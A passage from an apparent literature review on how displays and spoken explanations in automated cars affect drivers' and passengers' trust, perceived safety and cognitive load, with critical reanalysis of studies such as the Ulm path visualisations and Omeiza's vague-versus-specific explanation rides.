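One obvious difference is that Beller's symbol was a face, while Helldin's was a row of bars. People tend to trust machines with human features more. Kunze and colleagues expected their heartbeat display to raise trust too, but people who had it did not trust the car significantly more than the control group, even in clear air. The researchers suggest that only easily recognised human features, such as faces, raise trust. That would fit all three results, but the displays also differed in other ways. The face appeared only in unclear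 situations, so its absence may have reassured drivers, whereas bars and heartbeats can remind people of uncertainty all the time.

Another possibility is that average trust depends on how often the car is uncertain. Suppose that drivers with a display trust the car at 80% in clear weather and 40% in fog, while drivers without one trust it at 65% throughout. The display group would average 70% on a drive that is three-quarters clear and 50% on one that is three-quarters foggy. They would appear to trust the car more than the other group on the first drive and less on the second, even though the display works the same way on both. Kunze and colleagues found the drop in fog but not the extra trust in clear weather, so their data support this explanation for Helldin's result more than for Beller's.

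Drivers' ratings could also depend on when they give them and what has happened by then. An unannounced failure is likely to damage trust, but a driver who saw an uncertain face beforehand may conclude that the car at least recognised its limits. The control group in Beller's experiment had no such warning. If drivers had rated their trust only before any failures, the face might have lowered it. Everyone within each of the three experiments also drove the same scenario, so the order of events could have influenced the ratings.

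Drivers may also differ in whether they rate the car's driving alone or the car together with its warning display. If a car sometimes fails but reliably warns the driver, its warnings deserve much more trust than its driving.

Lee and Pitts (2026), in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, varied the accuracy of a confidence display in a simulator study with 20 drivers. When the displayed confidence matched the car's actual reliability, drivers made more correct decisions about whether to take over and trusted the system more. Showing uncertainty can therefore increase trust rather than reduce it, if the display is accurate. The study was small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

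An earlier experiment found that measuring acceptance alone may not reveal a poor display. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (2017), a car sometimes drifted out of its lane, and notifications of low confidence varied in how well they matched the need to take over. When they matched perfectly, fewer drivers responded late. When they matched badly and drivers could not see why the car might drift, drivers were least likely to take over in advance, which the researchers discuss as a "cry wolf" effect. But participants in all conditions judged automated driving with the notifications useful and acceptable.

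A warning also has to come early enough to be useful. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) showed 60 people simulated takeovers online, with or without an uncertainty alert before the request to take over. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze of the heartbeat experiment.) With the alert, people felt better prepared and better understood why they had to take over. Their trust, tiredness and stress also had less influence on the outcome. The alert made switching from another task only modestly easier. The study supports the earlier results on preparation, but its participants were not driving a real car, and feeling prepared does not guarantee that a driver will avoid a collision.

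Beller's and Helldin's experiments differ in the symbol, the number of levels and the situations that drivers met, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. The later studies make the accuracy of the warning and the mix of conditions more plausible explanations than the symbol alone. Giving drivers the face on one drive and the bars on another, with the same failures, would test the symbol's effect much better.

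### When lower trust is the better outcome

A supervising driver is the car's backup, but one who trusts the car completely has little reason to watch the road and will be slow to notice when to take over. *Do you trust me?* cites research in which higher trust went with longer takeover times and a greater tendency to do nothing, while drivers with lower trust were more likely to take over on their own initiative in critical situations. In the paper's own experiment, a person in the back seat secretly did some of the driving to imitate automation. After only a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car made a sudden evasive manoeuvre. The researchers infer that participants trusted the car, but they didn't ask participants about this, and surprise could also make people freeze.

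Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* that reliability promotes trust but may also impair monitoring. A driver whose car fails once a year gets almost no practice at taking over and is more tempted to look at a phone.

If people trust such a car too much, a display that reduces their trust makes that trust better calibrated. A designer who counted every fall in the trust rating as a failure might therefore reject a display that prevented crashes. To keep such a display on the Pareto front, the designer could add a measure of how well people take over, or replace the trust rating with a measure of how closely trust matches the car's ability.

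The heartbeat experiment comes close to such a measure, because its drivers' trust was lowest when they were most likely to have to take over. They also watched the road more and the tablet less as uncertainty rose. Each increase of ten percentage points in trust was associated with about 0.64 more search tasks completed per minute, which supports the idea that trusting drivers turn their attention elsewhere. *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context in autonomous vehicle* (2024) found similarly, with a different display, that people's trust matched the risk of the situation only when a panel showed them what was around the car and what was likely to happen next.

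However, lower trust does not always mean that people watch the road more. Helldin's drivers trusted the automation less but spent more time looking away from the road. They may have relied on the bars to alert them when they needed to take over. In that case, they took over faster because of the warning, and their lower trust was a side effect. Making drivers generally suspicious of the car would then bring no benefit, and drivers who relied on the bars could be worse off than drivers who had none if the bars failed to detect a problem.

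Ding, Hu and colleagues warn that too little trust can reduce acceptance and efficiency. A nervous driver may also switch off automation that was working well. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), an experiment on takeovers in complex city traffic, reports that sharing what the car had perceived led drivers to switch off the automation less often, without delaying their responses to takeover requests.

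### Why the argument weakens for passengers

All of the safety benefits above depend on a person who can steer or brake. A display lowers the driver's trust, so the driver watches the road more closely and then avoids a crash. A passenger in a Level 4 car without passenger controls cannot steer or brake to avoid one. A British government review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, makes a similar distinction about responsibility, stating that with self-driving technology the driver is no longer liable for the car's safe operation.

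A passenger would still have to make the effort to check the display, and if the car is safe, lower trust caused by the display could put them off using the car again.

Calibrated trust remains useful to passengers when they have a choice. Someone who knows that a robotaxi drives poorly in snow can take a train instead, so information about the car's limits may be most valuable before the ride starts. A stop button gives passengers some control during the ride. However, stopping on a fast road can be dangerous, and a false alarm could lead them to stop unnecessarily.

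Koo's results do not apply directly to passengers either. The full message may have improved steering, but a passenger does not steer, so only the effect on feelings would remain, and that might disappear too. If the students felt anxious because they had to interpret a long message while driving, a passenger with nothing else to do might follow it easily and find it reassuring.

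## Showing the car's planned path and other road users' predicted paths

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany have run a series of experiments in which people only watch a ride through a city, simulated or filmed, usually with graphics overlaid. Participants then rate their trust, cognitive load and, in most of the studies, perceived safety. Because the researchers added the graphics in layers, the series can show whether a layer that improves one rating also improves the others.

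### Detection, prediction and planning

An automated car has to detect the objects around it, predict what the moving ones will do, and plan its own path accordingly. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, gave each of these steps its own graphics:

- Detection: colour covers every object the car has recognised, with red for pedestrians and cyclists, blue for vehicles and yellow for signposts.
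- Prediction: a circle above each pedestrian or cyclist is dark blue if the car expects them to cross, light blue if it expects them to stay on the sidewalk, and yellow if it cannot tell. Arrows on the road show where other vehicles will probably go.
- Planning: similar arrows in front of the passenger's own car show the path it intends to take.

The arrows change from blue to pink as the car becomes less certain. OptiCarVis later let an optimiser switch each of these layers on or off.

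The circles come from an earlier virtual-reality experiment by Colley, Bräuner and colleagues, reported in *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load*. People found the symbols less demanding when they floated above the pedestrians than when they appeared on a tablet in the car.

If the planned path curves around a cyclist, the passenger can infer that the car has detected the cyclist. Detection colours alone don't show what the car will do next, so the planned path might increase trust the most.

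### Colouring what the car detects

Colley, Eder and colleagues tested the detection layer alone in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (2021). In a preliminary study, 32 people watched five simulated rides of about 50 seconds each. One ride had no display, two had a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, and two had an overlay. The colouring contained no errors. The overlay that marked signposts as well as road users scored 5.17 for trust, against 4.29 for no display, but the difference just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051).

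The researchers then filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm and used a real recognition model to colour the footage. Another 41 people watched the ride, which lasted just over three and a half minutes, once with the colours and once without.

| Rating | Without colours | With colours |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 16.61 | 21.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mental effort, 1 to 20 | 8.05 | 8.85 |

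Only the change in situation awareness was statistically significant. The colours made people feel better informed but had almost no effect on trust, and the gain that had seemed likely in the simulation did not appear. Forty-one participants are too few to rule out a small increase or decrease in trust.

Participants in this study also rated their own situation awareness, whereas drivers in the heartbeat experiment had to answer questions about the traffic. People who see colours on everything may feel better informed without having noticed more. The study did not measure perceived safety, so it cannot show whether feeling better informed made anyone feel safer.

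### Adding predictions and plans

For the 2022 study, Colley and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person watched one of eight versions of a filmed drive through a busy inner city. The versions covered every combination of the three layers, including one with no graphics. Each layer's effect can therefore be tested by comparing about 108 people who saw it with about 108 who did not.

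| Layer | Rating | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Mental effort, 1 to 20 | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Prediction | "Too many visualizations", 1 to 7 | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Prediction | Car recognises pedestrians perfectly, 1 to 7 | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Planning | Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.54 | 3.11 |

Showing other road users' predicted paths made the ride more demanding but had no reliable effect on trust. Trust fell when the interface showed the car's planned path, though mental effort did not reliably change.

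Colley and colleagues suggest that seeing the car's predictions about pedestrians led people to compare them with their own. That takes effort, and some of the car's predictions were wrong. People who saw the predictions also rated the car's steering lower, although every version of the film showed the same drive, so disappointment with the predictions may have affected their other judgements.

Perceived safety was highest with no graphics or with the detection colours alone. The effect of each layer depended on which others were present (p = 0.014), but no two of the eight versions differed reliably. With about 27 people per version, these results are weak evidence for any particular combination.

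In their discussion, the researchers write that they found no significant negative effects of the additional information, and they favour showing all three layers, with the option to switch each one off. This is hard to reconcile with the higher mental effort and lower trust they report. However, they accept lower ratings because they think people trusted the car too much without the graphics, which would mean that the graphics brought trust closer to what the car deserved.

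Better calibration could explain the effect of the detection colours and the circles above pedestrians, which came from real recognition software and included its mistakes. But the researchers drew the planned path by hand in a video editor, so its arrows contained no information about how well a real car plans. Lower trust among the people who saw the arrows is therefore not evidence of better calibration.

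### The 2023 study and its two headline effects

In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) focused on paths and how to draw their uncertainty. They first showed 280 people a two-minute simulated ride. One group saw no paths, and twelve groups saw the car's path and other vehicles' paths, drawn in styles that varied in shape, colour and transparency. The groups did not differ reliably in trust, perceived safety or mental effort. The researchers chose a coloured line for their next study, partly because earlier work had used one.

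The next study used real footage and real algorithms to calculate the paths. The software predicted six possible paths for each other vehicle over the next three seconds, and the display showed only the most likely one. The lines' colours ranged from blue for high certainty to red for low certainty. A person drove the car during filming, which left more computing power for recording, and the researchers calculated the paths afterwards.

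Altogether, 238 people watched the film, which lasted nearly seven minutes. Of these, 54 saw no paths, 62 saw only the car's own path, 61 saw only other vehicles' paths, and 61 saw both kinds.

The article's detailed results support the abstract's claim that showing the car's own path increased trust, but not its claim that showing other vehicles' predicted paths improved perceived safety. The results therefore do not show that the two graphics serve different goals.

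| Graphics | Effect on trust | Effect on perceived safety |
|---|---|---|
| Car's own path | 3.71 with it, 3.41 without (p = 0.004) | Not significant (p = 0.05) |
| Other vehicles' predicted paths | Not significant | Not significant |

The effect of showing the car's own path on perceived safety narrowly missed statistical significance, and the results section reports no effect of showing other vehicles' paths on perceived safety.

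The effect on trust is modest. A t-test calculated from the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.02, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.54 points for the increase. The study reported p = 0.004 from a rank-based test, which can give a different answer. Comparing all four groups at once gave p = 0.09. This does not contradict the result, because a test for any difference among the groups is less sensitive to a difference tied to a single graphic. The study also tested more than a dozen ratings, so one or two small p-values could have arisen by chance.

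The data do not establish that showing the car's own path affects trust more than perceived safety. The effect on trust was significant and the effect on perceived safety was not, but that does not mean the two effects differ reliably. Trust increased by about 0.31 standard deviations, and in a sample of this size, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations. If showing the car's own path raised perceived safety, as seems likely, the two effects were therefore nearly the same size.

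Colley and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether seeing the path affected trust and perceived safety differently. One could test this by converting each person's two ratings to standard deviations, subtracting one from the other, and checking whether the result depended on seeing the path. The data are compatible with the path helping trust and perceived safety about equally.

Showing other vehicles' predicted paths raised ratings of how well the car braked and accelerated from 5.24 to 5.67 out of 7, and ratings of its steering from 5.51 to 5.93. People gave the automation more credit for driving that a human had done, but they did not reliably trust it more or feel safer. Unlike in 2022, the predicted paths did not increase mental effort. The 2023 display left out the circles above pedestrians, and the streets were calmer, so people had less to follow.

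### Why the same path lowered trust in 2022 and raised it in 2023

Showing the car's planned path lowered trust by 0.43 points in the 2022 study and raised it by 0.30 points in the 2023 study. The difference of 0.73 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The questionnaire cannot explain it either, because both studies used the same two trust items. Both studies also recruited people in the United States online and showed each person only one version of the ride.

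However, the two studies used different paths. Participants in the 2022 study saw hand-drawn arrows in a crowded street, while those in the 2023 study saw a line that planning software had calculated for a quieter route. The 2023 participants had also read beforehand what the line and its colours meant, whereas the introduction in the 2022 study didn't explain the arrows or their colours. Someone who doesn't know that pink stands for uncertainty may think pink arrows mean that something is wrong.

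People may also need other graphics to make sense of the path. In the 2022 study, they found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear when they saw its path without the detection colours, but clearer when they saw both. A path that bends for no visible reason could well be unsettling. This explanation is incomplete, though, because showing the car's planned path raised trust in the 2023 study without any detection colours. Showing hand-drawn and calculated paths on the same film, with and without an introduction, would help separate the possible causes.

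The conflict is easy to miss in later summaries. In a 2026 article on displays that people used over several days, Colley and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of the layers in which showing the car's planned path increased trust and showing other road users' predicted paths increased cognitive load. The cognitive load result matches the 2022 study, but that study found the opposite for trust. Designers who rely on the summary would overestimate how well established the benefit of showing the planned path is.

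### When a child runs into the road

The layered displays ran throughout the ride, even when little was happening. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) tested displays for moments when a passenger is most likely to want an explanation. Twenty people took five virtual-reality rides of about three minutes each. On every ride, the car braked for a child chasing a ball, a person with a visual impairment, and a dog.

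One ride had no display. The others had a warning with text on a small head-up display, a turquoise circle and text attached to the person or animal, a strip of light that flashed in the relevant direction, or an overlay that coloured all important objects by priority and added text in emergencies. The text gave both the car's action and the reason for it, for example "Vehicle brakes, child on street". In Koo and colleagues' study, drivers felt worst when they heard a message with both parts, but these passengers felt much safer with such text than with no display.

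| Display | Perceived safety | Trust | Acceptance | Cognitive load (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 3.80 | −0.41 | 5.35 |
| Head-up text | 6.21 | 5.44 | 0.91 | 3.85 |
| Circle and text | 6.19 | 5.69 | 0.90 | 4.00 |
| Light strip | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| Priority colours and text | 5.76 | 5.41 | 0.80 | 6.80 |

Acceptance is the average of the usefulness and satisfaction scores. Only 15 people gave these scores because the questionnaire was missing for the first five participants. Every display scored reliably better than no display on perceived safety, trust, usefulness and satisfaction, but the displays did not differ reliably from each other on any of these ratings.

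The benefit over no display is much larger than any in the 2022 and 2023 studies. One likely reason is that emergencies need explaining. Another is that everyone experienced all five rides and read before the ride without a display that it would have none. They knew the display was missing and could hardly have called it useful. In the 2022 and 2023 studies, people who saw no graphics had nothing to compare the ride with.

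The questionnaires showed no differences between the displays, but the study may have been too small to detect them. With 20 people and ten pairs of rides to compare, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more. Participants did have clear favourites when they ranked the five rides. Head-up text came first, with an average rank of 1.80, followed by the circle at 2.10. The priority colours came last among the displays, at 3.35. The questionnaires may not have measured something that mattered to people, such as how irritating a display would be on a daily commute.

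The averages also show that a tiny difference in scores or an added goal can change which displays are on the Pareto front. On perceived safety, trust and acceptance, the circle dominates the light strip and the priority colours. It fails to dominate the head-up text only because the text scored 0.02 points higher on perceived safety and 0.01 higher on acceptance, differences that are meaningless in a sample of 20. If cognitive load counts as a fourth goal, the light strip returns to the front because it has the lowest load. The priority colours remain dominated, and they were more demanding than having no display. Colley and colleagues found only one reliable difference in load, and their article is inconsistent about which two displays it was between.

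### One predicted path or several

*Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Peillard and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies that used recorded videos of simulated rides. One compared single and multiple predicted paths and destinations. A single path worked best for both trust and perceived safety, and people found displays with several possible destinations less clear and less helpful.

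This agrees with the 2022 finding that predictions can add clutter, and with the 2023 decision to draw only the most likely path for each vehicle. It does not support the idea that showing paths helps one goal at the expense of the other. Colley, Meinhardt and colleagues (2023) found a similar result for air taxis. In their online study, 99 people rated seven ways of showing the flight path, and a plain line scored highest on both trust and perceived safety.

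Another of the three studies by Tran and colleagues compared two positions for displaying the time left before the car would reach an object. Trust and perceived safety were higher when the time appeared at the object's position in the scene than when it stayed in a fixed place on the screen. In the critical-situations study, by contrast, text in a fixed place did about as well as text attached to the child or dog. The number of things in view may explain the difference. A passenger can easily connect "child on street" with the only child on the street, but a countdown in the corner of the windshield could refer to any of several cars.

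The remaining study by Tran and colleagues tested ways of highlighting objects, including boxes, spotlights, arrows and colouring like that in the Ulm studies. No method was best in every scene. Boxes and spotlights worked better when something partly hid the object or the scene was ambiguous. A display that works well on an open road may therefore work badly at a crowded junction, and researchers cannot detect this if they test with only one film.

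A single path also leaves out information that a passenger might need to judge the car. Suppose the car's software calculates a 45% chance that an oncoming vehicle will turn and a 40% chance that it will go straight on. One line shows only the turn, and unless its colour makes the uncertainty obvious, the passenger will think the prediction is more certain than it is. The clearer display would then get higher ratings for trust and perceived safety partly because it hides this uncertainty. To find out whether people trust a single path too much, researchers would need to include rides in which the other vehicle does not follow it.

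## Explanations that reveal the car's recognition errors

Vague explanations can hide a car's mistakes as well as its uncertainty. If the car mistakes a van for a bus, the announcement "bus ahead" reveals the error to any passenger who looks up, whereas "vehicle ahead" is still true. Omeiza and colleagues tested whether passengers are more at ease with the vague version. They use the term "transparency paradox" for the possibility that openness about minor errors helps engineers and operators but makes passengers anxious.

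### Three rides with correct driving

The 39 participants, aged 18 to 59, sat in an arcade seat with a steering wheel and pedals. They wore a virtual-reality headset showing a city from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They drove for two minutes to get used to the simulation, then took three rides of four to six minutes each as passengers in a Level 4 car. They could not take control during the rides.

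A voice announced what the car had detected ("motorbike crossing my lane") and gave reasons for its actions ("Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane"). The wording and the number of errors differed between rides:

- Vague: the voice used "road user" for every pedestrian, "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a car, and "traffic sign" for every traffic light, without giving its colour. This wording hid all recognition errors.
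- Specific with few errors: 1 of 22 explanations was wrong. It described a car as a van.
- Specific with many errors: 12 of 24 explanations were wrong. One described a pedestrian as a cyclist, and another described a green light as switched off.

The researchers based the lower error rate on published tests of recognition software and chose the higher one to represent an unrealistically poor system. They added the errors when editing the explanations, so the errors never affected the driving. On all three rides, the car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions.

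During each ride, participants pressed a button whenever an explanation or a driving decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. After the ride, they answered three questions about perceived safety, three about anxiety and one about whether they had felt like taking over, all on seven-point scales.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
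| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The next table gives the p-values that Omeiza and colleagues report for each pair of rides.

| Rating | Vague vs few errors | Vague vs many errors | Few vs many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | Not significant | Not significant | 0.017 |
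| Anxiety | Not significant | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Urge to take over | No p-value given | 0.017 | 0.61 |

Between the two specific rides, perceived safety fell by 1.07 points and anxiety rose by 1.14, each about 0.8 standard deviations. The urge to take over rose by only 0.3 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Of the three ratings, only the urge to take over differed noticeably between the vague ride and the ride with few errors.

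Two of the p-values need correcting. The researchers say they multiplied each one by three to allow for the three comparisons. Recalculating from the published ranks gives the same figures for anxiety, but the 0.017 for the urge to take over matches the uncorrected value. The corrected value would be about 0.05, which is borderline. The 0.017 for perceived safety is the same as the p-value for all three rides together. For the two specific rides, the ranks give about 0.03, which is still significant.

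### What the abstract claimed

The results of the 2024 preprint do not support its abstract's statement that vague explanations "led to lower feelings of safety". Perceived safety on the ride with vague explanations was only 0.04 points lower than on the ride with few errors, and 1.03 points higher than on the ride with many errors. Neither difference was statistically significant.

However, the larger difference was close to significant, with a p-value of about 0.07 after correction, calculated from the published ranks. The study therefore does not rule out an effect of hiding many errors on perceived safety and, if anything, suggests that hiding them increases it.

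In the 2025 journal version, Omeiza and colleagues corrected the abstract to say that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer. But the discussion still describes a preference for specific explanations when the car makes few errors. The questionnaire did not ask participants which explanations they preferred. Their comments give the claim some support, since ten people called the explanations on the ride with few errors plausible and only two said this of the vague ones.

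### What the three rides cannot separate

The two rides with specific explanations were equally detailed, so detail cannot explain why passengers were more anxious on one of them. The car's recognition errors are the more likely cause. Measuring the effect of openness itself requires comparing rides in cars that recognise objects equally well. Vague explanations lowered anxiety by 1.12 points if the car on that ride recognised objects as poorly as the one with many errors, but made almost no difference if it did so as well as the one with few errors.

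The researchers did not test every combination of wording and error rate. A second ride with vague explanations and more errors of the same kind would have sounded the same to passengers, so its absence matters little. A ride with specific explanations and no errors would have been more useful, because it would have shown whether the single mistake did any harm. Every ride included explanations, so the study cannot show whether any of the three versions was better than no explanation.

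Each ride also had its own route. The researchers varied the order of the rides but did not try each set of explanations on every route, so differences in traffic may have affected the ratings. Five people commented on aggressive driving after the ride with many errors, compared with one after the vague ride. Either the driving was more aggressive on that route, or the wrong explanations made similar driving seem worse.

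The vague explanations may also have been a poor test of vagueness because their wording was unnatural. People do not normally call a traffic light a "traffic sign", and six participants found the explanations on that ride unintelligible. One would have been more comfortable hearing whether the light was red or green. A more natural phrase, such as "stopping for someone crossing", might have hidden the same errors without confusing anyone.

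The study measured neither trust nor acceptance. In the comments, six people expressed distrust after the ride with many errors, one after the vague ride and none after the ride with few errors. This suggests that trust fell along with perceived safety, but comments from a few people cannot show by how much.

### The earlier report on vague and specific explanations

A year earlier, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) compared only the vague ride and the specific ride with one error. Perceived safety and anxiety did not differ reliably, but passengers felt a stronger urge to take over with specific explanations (3.31 against 2.79, p = 0.037).

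This study is almost certainly not independent of the later one, because it has the same number of participants and the same averages. It also reports average ranks of up to 2.22, which must come from a comparison of three rides, because ranks for two rides can't average more than 2.

The evidence for the stronger urge is therefore weaker than it looks. When all three rides are included, the published ranks give a p-value for this comparison of about 0.06 before correction and 0.19 after.

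If the effect is real, the single error may not have caused it. The researchers suggest that detailed explanations helped passengers understand how the car made decisions and notice where they would have driven differently. One participant wanted to take over because some of the car's decisions did not match their own. A passenger can want to take over without feeling anxious or unsafe, which would explain why the three ratings did not all change together.

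### Wrong explanations for the same scene

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of different routes by showing people the same driving with different explanations. Their 232 participants in the United States, whose average age was 23.6, watched 10- to 30-second videos of simulated driving online. The car always drove correctly in situations such as a flat tyre, a pedestrian in fog or a driver cutting in front of it.

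Each person saw nine scenes three times. A message on the dashboard, also read aloud, described the car's action and the reason for it. In one version, both were right, as in "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". In another, the message wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason for braking. In the third, the action was wrong as well, as in "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road".

| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
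|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 0 to 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability, 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were significant (p < 0.001). After allowing for differences between people and scenes, the researchers estimated that an explanation with a wrong reason lowered satisfaction by 3.24 points, confidence in the driving by 1.46 and comfort by 1.08. When the explanation also stated the wrong action, they fell by 4.16, 2.29 and 1.85. People mainly blamed the explanation, but they also rated the driving lower even though it had not changed, as people did in the 2022 Ulm study.

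Explanations that wrongly described the car as doing something that would have caused a crash lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by 0.46, compared with less dangerous mistakes. Comfort fell by 0.38, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.07), although the paper's discussion describes people as far less comfortable.

Riskier scenes made people less comfortable even when the explanation was accurate. A wrong reason reduced comfort less in riskier scenes, perhaps because comfort was already lower, but reduced it more in scenes that were hard to drive. These opposite effects are hard to interpret because people tended to rate the same scenes as both risky and difficult (a correlation of 0.69).

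The study cannot show whether comfort and trust respond differently to errors, because the researchers asked participants how comfortable they would feel relying on the car and used the answers as a proxy for trust. Satisfaction with an explanation is related to acceptance but narrower, since someone could dislike one explanation and still want the interface.

The effects are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary ride. Participants saw an accurate version of every scene, which made the mistakes easy to spot, and two-thirds of the videos contained an error. Each clip had only one message, whereas the passengers in Omeiza's study heard one error among 21 correct explanations. Even so, participants' general trust in automated cars was no lower after the experiment than before it, so they seem to have judged the cars in the videos separately from automated cars as a whole. They did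 feel that they understood automated cars' decisions less well.

Kaufman and colleagues advise carmakers to deploy explanations only if they are confident the explanations are accurate, or "potentially not at all". Accuracy clearly helps, but the advice to omit explanations goes beyond the data, because every version tested in the study included one. People might prefer an occasional wrong explanation to hard braking with no explanation.

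### The case for hiding harmless errors

Passengers gain little from learning that the car has confused a van with a bus if the mistake does not change the driving. Knowing about it can also spoil the ride, because a main attraction of a self-driving car is that nobody has to supervise it. After the ride with many errors, one participant in the study by Omeiza and colleagues described wanting to look at the buildings but feeling obliged to check the car's decisions.

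Vague explanations can also be honest. "Vehicle ahead" is true of both a van and a bus, and people often leave out such details. Engineers similarly set aside some recognition errors when they assess safety. *The missing link* (2021), an article on safety arguments for recognition software, counts only hazardous misperceptions. It gives the example of failing to detect a vehicle, which may be dangerous nearby but harmless far away.

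If one wrong word in an explanation makes people doubt good driving, as Kaufman's results suggest, they may avoid a car that would have served them well. Omeiza and colleagues cite a similar reaction in *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024), where people were sceptical of automated cars' abilities in difficult scenes after seeing how the algorithms performed.

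### The case against hiding them

However, these doubts may be reasonable. A car relies on its recognition software to drive, so even a harmless error is evidence about how well the car will drive in the future.

Suppose that one car in ten has poor recognition software and gets half of its explanations wrong, while the others get 5% wrong. By Bayes' rule, a passenger who hears one wrong explanation should raise the probability of being in a poor car from 10% to

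0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

If the passenger instead hears 21 correct explanations and one wrong one, the car is almost certainly good. Specific explanations can therefore justify confidence as well as doubt, and passengers' ratings on the ride with few errors are consistent with this. Vague explanations sound the same in both kinds of car and leave the probability at 10%, so passengers would trust good and poor cars equally, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

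The calculation assumes that explanations and driving depend on the same recognition software, which may not be true. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) tested LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, on five traffic scenes. It answered ordinary questions correctly but failed on misleading ones, such as why a car was turning left when it was turning right. If a car used a separate model like this only to talk to passengers, the model's mistakes would reveal little about the driving, and passengers would have no easy way of knowing that. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the two systems, but warn that these could mislead people if the systems are connected.

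Designers also cannot make a car hide only its harmless errors, because its software cannot detect when it has mistaken, say, a van for a bus. They have to make the wording vague in advance, which will hide some serious errors too. Confusing a bicycle with a motorbike may make no difference at a red light, but it can matter a great deal when the car is estimating how quickly the rider will reach a junction.

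Designers could reduce the conflict by choosing how much detail to give for each kind of object. Passengers care whether a light is red or green, and the car needs to get this right, so the explanation should include the colour. It rarely matters whether the stopped vehicle ahead is a van or a bus, so the explanation could just say "vehicle". Alternatively, the car could use the broader word only when its software is unsure, though this would not catch errors made with high confidence. It could also tell passengers that it is unsure. *When2Talk* (2026), on when an in-car assistant should speak, cites research in which information about uncertainty helped people judge a system's capabilities, much as the heartbeat display did for drivers.

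### Separate explanations for passengers and remote operators

The conflict is partly about who receives the information. Remote operators help automated cars and sometimes take control of them. Omeiza and colleagues argue that these operators could use details of recognition errors to decide when to step in, and that developers could use records of the errors to improve the software. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that traffic police and emergency responders may also need explanations.

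A car could therefore give the passenger and the operator different messages about the same object. The passenger might hear "slowing for a vehicle", while the operator's screen shows that the software gives a 55% probability that the object is a bus and 40% that it is a van. The passenger would stay calm, and the operator, who can act on an error, would have a chance to notice it.

Neither Omeiza's nor Kaufman's study tested operators, so the benefit to them is an assumption. More detail can mislead professionals as well. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding* (2025) warns that poorly chosen explanations can lead to overtrust and complacency. For example, an operator who sees boxes around detected objects may overlook a pedestrian the car has failed to detect.

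Separate messages also give the company evidence that passengers don't see, and a company that profits from repeat rides has a reason to keep passengers calm. Omeiza and colleagues recommend making safety reports available and following principles of honesty and informed consent. A company could publish its error rates in a form people can read before booking, and let passengers ask for more detail during the ride. This would preserve much of the calm without asking people to trust the car blindly, although nobody in these experiments had that choice.

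If operators look at a car only when it requests help, they will not see mistakes that its software makes with high confidence, because those mistakes do not trigger a request. Engineers may find them in the records afterwards, but during the ride only the passenger is in a position to notice that the car has identified a pedestrian as a "cyclist". A voice announcement that says "road user" instead hides this error from the passenger.

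## How much to explain and when: road tests and robotaxi rides

In most of the experiments so far, the car explained itself throughout the ride or at every event. If passengers become uneasy mainly because the explanations are too many or badly timed, designers could have the car explain less or wait for a better moment. This might preserve the benefits for trust and perceived safety without making the ride less comfortable.

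### How much information, and what kind

*Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) compares three amounts of spoken information in a highly automated car. Average trust rose from 3.10 with the least information to 3.97 with a medium amount, but was no higher with the most (3.94). Perceived safety also varied with the amount overall (p = 0.034), but no two versions differed reliably. With about 35 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

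Some of these participants were blind or visually impaired. The researchers found no reliable sign that extra detail helped them more than it helped sighted participants, even though they could not check the voice against the view outside. Sighted participants reported higher cognitive load than they did (10.33 against 7.11).

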